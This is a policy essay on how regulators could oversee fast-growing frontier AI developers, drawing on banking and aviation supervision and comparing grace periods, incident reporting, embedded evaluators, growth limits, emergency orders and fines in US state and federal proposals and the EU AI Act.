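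Bank supervisors can measure risk better than AI regulators can. Bank losses are counted in dollars, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues had four decades of data on them. The Fed could calculate that SVB was $14 billion short under the old liquidity rule, but no regulator can calculate a similar shortfall in an AI developer's safeguards. This weakens the case for copying precise ratios from banking. It doesn't justify waiting for better numbers, because the Fed had good numbers for SVB and still delayed acting.

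Bank and airline supervisors get much of their power over fast-growing companies from licensing. BaFin could limit N26's growth under the German Banking Act, and the FAA could ground ValuJet, because neither company could legally operate without official permission. American AI developers need no licence to train a model. A regulator that can't restrict or withdraw a licence has to rely on fines or lawsuits, and the FCA's experience suggests that these work slowly against a company that is still growing.

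Some AI accidents might also be harder to recover from than accidents in banking or aviation. Deposit insurance can repay a failed bank's customers, and an airline can stop flying the day its regulator orders it to. A company whose model weights have been stolen cannot get the copies back by shutting down. AI regulators therefore have reason to act earlier than bank supervisors usually do, at least on security.

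The largest American banks have examiners who follow them all year, meet their managers and read internal reports. SVB's examiners used this access to warn senior officials on 1 December 2022 that clients had already moved out $49 billion that year. No AI regulator has comparable staff inside the companies. Such staff would see far more than an outsider can, but they would depend on their superiors' support. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites people familiar with the Fed's supervision division who said that supervisors sidelined some examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman.

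## What to require while a company catches up, and how to enforce it

American AI regulators have no licence to withdraw, so they have to rely on specific duties and penalties for breaching them. When a developer first comes under the rules, the regulator has to decide how soon the developer must comply.

### How long a newly covered company has

California and New York give a company no explicit grace period once it becomes a large frontier developer. It must have a published safety framework from that day. The company does get some notice, because its status depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. If its revenue passes $500 million in July, it knows it will count as large in January.

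Illinois requires the framework from 1 January 2028 and also requires a yearly outside audit. A company must hire its auditor by that date or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, has a similar grace period. Under the July House text, a large developer must publish a framework, hire an auditor and register within 90 days of first qualifying, or a year after the bill becomes law if that is later. The 90-day wait does not apply to the deployment and incident reports that the bill requires from every frontier developer. These terms may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

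The invented company from earlier, with 60 staff and $3 billion, finishes training its first frontier model in late January 2027. In July it starts selling access, which brings in $80 million a month.

| Rule | Counts as large | Framework due | Auditor hired by |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | No audit required |
| Illinois | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
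| FRONTIER Act, if it became law on 1 March 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, if it had been law for years | 1 August 2027 | 30 October 2027 | 30 October 2027 |

Even the earliest of these dates comes nine months after the company has a finished model.

Ninety days is enough time to write a safety framework but not to carry out a serious one, because most of the urgent security measures on RAND's list take about a year. The state laws require a company to comply with its own framework, as would the FRONTIER Act, so a company that has to publish in a hurry has good reason to promise only what it already does. The bill would limit this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

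Lawmakers could instead match each deadline to the work involved, and count from the start of the first large training run:

| When | What the company should have |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | A named responsible officer, a way to report incidents, protection for staff who raise concerns |
| 90 days later | A plan with a date for each missing safeguard; outside evaluators with access |
| Before employees use the finished model | Tests for dangerous abilities; the weights on a few closely watched systems |
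| Before customers use it | Monitoring for misuse |
| One year after the start | The rest of RAND's urgent measures, with an outside check |

The hypothetical company would reach the first three of these stages within about four months. A company should not be able to reset the original dates by revising its plan, as xAI could have done when it reissued its draft framework.

### The tools and their legal status

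| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Main cost to a 60-person lab |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | New York and Illinois will require only a contact person, at large developers; a safety chief is a proposal | One senior person's time |
| Incident reports | In force in California; enacted in New York and Illinois | Staff who can recognise an incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Enacted in California, Illinois and Connecticut | Small |
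| Evaluators inside the company | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI; proposed in Congress | Researchers' time, some loss of secrecy |
| Limits on release, customers or training | Proposed | Later sales or later models |
| Safety conditions in investment contracts | Apparently untried as a regulatory tool | Slower access to cash |
| Emergency orders | Proposed | None until the government issues one |

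A **responsible officer** gives the regulator someone to question, but someone named only as a contact may have no authority inside the company. Representative Jayapal's charter framework would require an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would also have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast. One officer would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, based on salaries xAI has advertised. In a small lab, though, the best candidate may also be one of the few people who understand the model.

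The likely failure is that a company appoints an officer but doesn't keep them informed. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an officer who has seen no test results can certify that no test found a danger without committing perjury. A regulator should ask for proof that the officer can delay a training run or a release, and for a record of each time they have done so.

**Incident reporting** requires little work from a company until something goes wrong. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT. Illinois also chose a 72-hour deadline.

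The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The FRONTIER Act counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident. That definition is better for a company still catching up on safety, because thieves may not use a stolen model until months later.

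A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. OpenAI took about two months in 2026 to understand what its AI agents were doing. A short monthly statement of what a company checked and what it found, even if it found nothing, would show the regulator whether the company was looking for incidents.

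**Whistleblower protection** can expose problems that management would rather keep quiet. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Connecticut's law focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

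These protections may be weakest at the companies where a regulator most needs them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a company with no safety team has hardly any such employees. In a lab of 60, colleagues can also often guess who made an anonymous report. Lawmakers could extend the protections to every employee and contractor, and let them report directly to the regulator.

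### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

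No law requires either arrangement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the September accord six technology executives signed with President Trump also relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. Dario Amodei has since proposed making evaluators with "employee-like access" part of federal law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

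The FRONTIER Act would require something close to this, but only at very large developers. They would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Developers in the large tier would get only the annual audit, which checks whether they have followed their own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

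A young company probably needs continuous evaluation more than a yearly audit, because much can change between audits. Two evaluators at the top of xAI's advertised salary range would cost $880,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the invented company's AI spending. Its researchers would also have to spend time explaining their work, and the company would worry about leaks. The FRONTIER Act lets companies impose reasonable security rules on verifiers, who must disclose any restriction that materially limited their work.

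There may be too few qualified evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a neolab would compete with them for the same people. An evaluator that a company chooses and pays might also soften its criticism to keep the work. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning the evaluators and billing the company. It would still have to act on their reports, and SVB's supervisors were slow to act on their own examiners' findings.

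### Limits on release, customers or training

A limit holds something back until the company passes a test.

To limit misuse, the regulator could delay a release or cap the number of customers, as BaFin did at N26. But the number of customers may be a poor measure of exposure, since one business customer could run thousands of AI agents. A cap on the computing power the company uses to serve customers would be harder to get around. To guard against theft and accidents during internal use, the regulator could bar the company from training a larger model until its security and testing are good enough for its current one.

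All of these limits are still proposals in the United States. Amodei's outline would let the government block models that fail independent tests, and would require a company to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models. It could also legally require the 60- to 90-day wait between models.

The invented company would give up about $80 million in sales for each month it delayed its launch. Some of those sales would only be postponed, so the true cost is probably lower, although a competitor might win some of the customers for good. A release limit therefore gives the company a strong incentive to finish its safety work, but also to make the tests easy, so the regulator or an independent evaluator should choose them.

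### Safety conditions in investment contracts

Investors could pay in instalments and release the later ones as the company meets safety conditions. In the invented company's $3 billion round, they might pay $1 billion at once, $1 billion when outsiders confirm that the company has secured its weights, and the last $1 billion when its tests for dangerous abilities work. This would give the company a financial reason to hire testers early and keep its resources from growing so far beyond its safety capacity.

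Regulators could not count on investors to enforce these terms. Investors who want a quick launch can waive a condition, and a founder with several offers can choose the investor who asks for least. A law could require companies above a funding threshold to include certain conditions in their funding contracts and to tell the regulator before anyone waives one. But the conditions would have little effect on a company that already has enough cash to train its model. They are most useful at the first large funding round, before other duties apply.

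### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier developer's model if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

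The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Emergency orders could cost a company a great deal, but only if the government uses them. That would be difficult because officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and a company in transition may lack the tests to reveal one. The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies close known gaps earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong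 post, makes a similar criticism. A power to impose the limits described above would address much of this criticism.

### What a fine costs

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Against a $20 billion funding round, such as xAI's in January 2026, that is

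$1 million / $20 billion = 0.005%

The legislature cut an earlier maximum of $10 million, which would have been 0.05%. The penalty clause omits frontier developers with less revenue. The invented company has owed California incident reports since it began training in October 2026, but the clause sets no fine for withholding them.

A fine based only on turnover would not work against a company with no revenue, because the fine would be zero. The EU's AI Act avoids this with a fixed alternative. Under Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

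Article 101 has no concession for small and medium-sized companies, so the €15 million maximum still applies to the invented company, which counts as medium-sized. Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, limits such companies' fines to the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. That limit would be zero for a company without turnover, so a similar clause in Article 101 could have protected the invented company completely. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, so a small company might pay much less than the maximum.

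California's failed SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Any company that trains a large model has to pay for computing power, so a fine based on that cost works even if the company has no sales.

Suppose the invented company breaks a rule for 30 days, that the rule applies to it, and that this is its first violation:

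| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of the $3 billion raised |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, once the company counts as large | $1 million | 0.03% |
| EU AI Act, with no turnover | €15 million | About 0.5% |
| SB 1047, on $280 million of computing power | $28 million | 0.9% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $30 million | 1% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $300 million | 10% |

The FRONTIER Act's fines are larger than those in Illinois and New York because each day counts as a new violation, with fines of up to $1 million for breaching ordinary duties and $10 million for breaching emergency orders. They also apply to frontier developers without revenue. The fine for failing to register as a large developer is much smaller, at $10,000 a day. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and New York's fines follow the same pattern.

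A month's delay would postpone $80 million of the company's sales, more than every fine in the table except the last. If the company expected regulators to catch only one breach in four, a $30 million fine would have an expected cost of $7.5 million. A regulator needs powers besides fines, and the FRONTIER Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to comply. An order to stop using a model until the company has met its duties would threaten a lab with $3 billion in the bank much more than a fine would.

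No well-known penalty had been imposed under SB 53 by early December 2026, but investigations can go on for months before anyone announces them. California's first official annual reports under the law, due from 1 January 2027 according to ZwillGen (2025), may give a clearer picture. In February 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an AI oversight program with investigators and subpoena power, according to a personal blog post, *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (Ho, 2026). His office was already investigating xAI over Grok's sexualised images, which are not among the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers.

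### The regulator's own lag

A new AI regulator will also have to build expertise while its workload grows. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill establishes the responsible official in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organisations, and which changes to a model need a new assessment. The office would also have to review every incident report from developers.

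The federal government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but Congress had not formally authorised it when lawmakers released the Great American AI Act draft in June 2026. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is a twelfth of the invented company's spending on AI. It would pay about 225 people at the top of xAI's advertised salary range, leaving nothing for computing power.

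The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A centre that needed three weeks for each model and could test two at once would test about 35 models a year. If companies submitted more than that, it would have to keep them waiting or shorten the tests. The institute suggests that while there are only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That advantage would shrink if many new labs reached the frontier.

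New York and Illinois will charge large developers for their supervision, which spares taxpayers and lets the budget grow with the industry. But a company pays only after it qualifies as large, so the regulator gets the money too late to prepare for that company. A better rule would charge every company when it starts a large training run. A fee of 0.5% of the cost of computing power would bring in $1.4 million from the invented company's run, enough to hire three experts at the top of xAI's pay range.

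New York has an advantage in giving oversight to its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and can write new rules as needed. California's agency lacks such broad power to write rules. Both states might have to defend their laws in court, because President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

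An understaffed regulator should decide in advance what work it will drop. Reading every safety framework closely would be less useful than checking model-weight security at the few companies that are about to finish much larger models. The regulator could also borrow specialists from national laboratories and security agencies, and assign a team to a company when its training run starts, to avoid staffing delays like the Federal Reserve's at Silicon Valley Bank.

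### Would growth limits protect the largest companies?

Established developers already have customers, revenue and safety teams, so a limit on growth could keep a young rival small while they pull further ahead. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, makes a related point when he argues that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

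A limit that depends on a company's age or size could put newcomers at a real disadvantage, but applying the same test to everyone would reduce it. Anthropic's backlog of security work in November 2026 suggests that some established developers would also fail parts of a strict test. A regulator could help newcomers further by sharing test methods, accepting one audit for several states and giving them a date for a decision. Some disadvantage would remain. N26's growth stalled under its cap, and an AI company could lose researchers as well as customers during a long delay. Lawmakers have to accept some loss of competition if they want to stop companies from growing faster than they can manage.

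A neolab can pay for safety work before it has any sales because its money comes from investors, though a lack of sales would be a serious problem for an ordinary startup. Each year, ten well-paid safety staff would cost the invented company about 0.15% of its $3 billion. A limit on larger training runs would leave it with more cash, because it would spend less on computing power.

Investors might refuse to fund a company under such a limit, and a lab nearly out of cash could then cut its safety team first. To guard against this, the regulator could require the company to set aside a year's safety budget before it starts a large run. The regulator could also ease the limit in steps as safeguards start to work, so that the company earns some revenue before it has finished them all.

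### When to lift the extra rules

A fixed period is a poor basis for ending the rules, because companies do not reliably catch up as they get older. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers suggest a better approach. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company has met them or the risk has passed. A regulator could set similar conditions for the whole transition period:

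1. Outsiders have tried to defeat each safeguard the company needs now, and have failed.
2. The safeguards have worked for six months, through at least one major release.
3. The responsible officer has used the power to delay a run or a release, or has rehearsed it in front of outsiders.
4. The company already has the safeguards that its next planned model will need.
5. It has no overdue incident reports or repairs.

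The first condition needs enough trials to detect a low failure rate. A filter that lets through 1% of forbidden requests has a 37% chance of blocking all of a random sample of 100, but only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of blocking all of a sample of 300. A perfect score on 300 varied requests is therefore fairly good evidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of requests like these. It is weaker evidence that the filter would stop a determined attacker, who will look for requests that the testers did not think of.

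Suppose the invented company applies on 1 March 2028. It has been selling access to its model for eight months under a customer cap, and it plans to start a run of 10^27 operations in April, five times the size of its first.

| Condition | What the evaluators find | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards resist outsiders | The filter blocks all 300 requests; a hired team fails to copy a dummy file of weights | Yes |
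| Six months of working safeguards | Both have worked since August, through a major release in November | Yes |
| Power to delay | The officer held back the November release for two weeks | Yes |
| Ready for the next model | The model will need four independent layers of security; the company has two | No |
| Nothing overdue | The company has made every report and repair on time | Yes |

The regulator should lift the customer cap, because the company can manage the model it is selling. It should keep the limit on larger training runs until the other two layers work, and leave the evaluators in place to check those layers. It should also specify what the two missing layers must do and promise a decision within, say, 60 days of the company's next application, because the company would have little reason to apply if it could stay out of transition only by never training a stronger model.

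The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because the company has to build safeguards before its next model or postpone the training run. It also guards against the kind of rapid growth that followed Monzo's approval.

The extra rules should end once the company has met all five conditions. But the evaluators should return before the company starts a training run ten times larger than its last or doubles its customers within six months.
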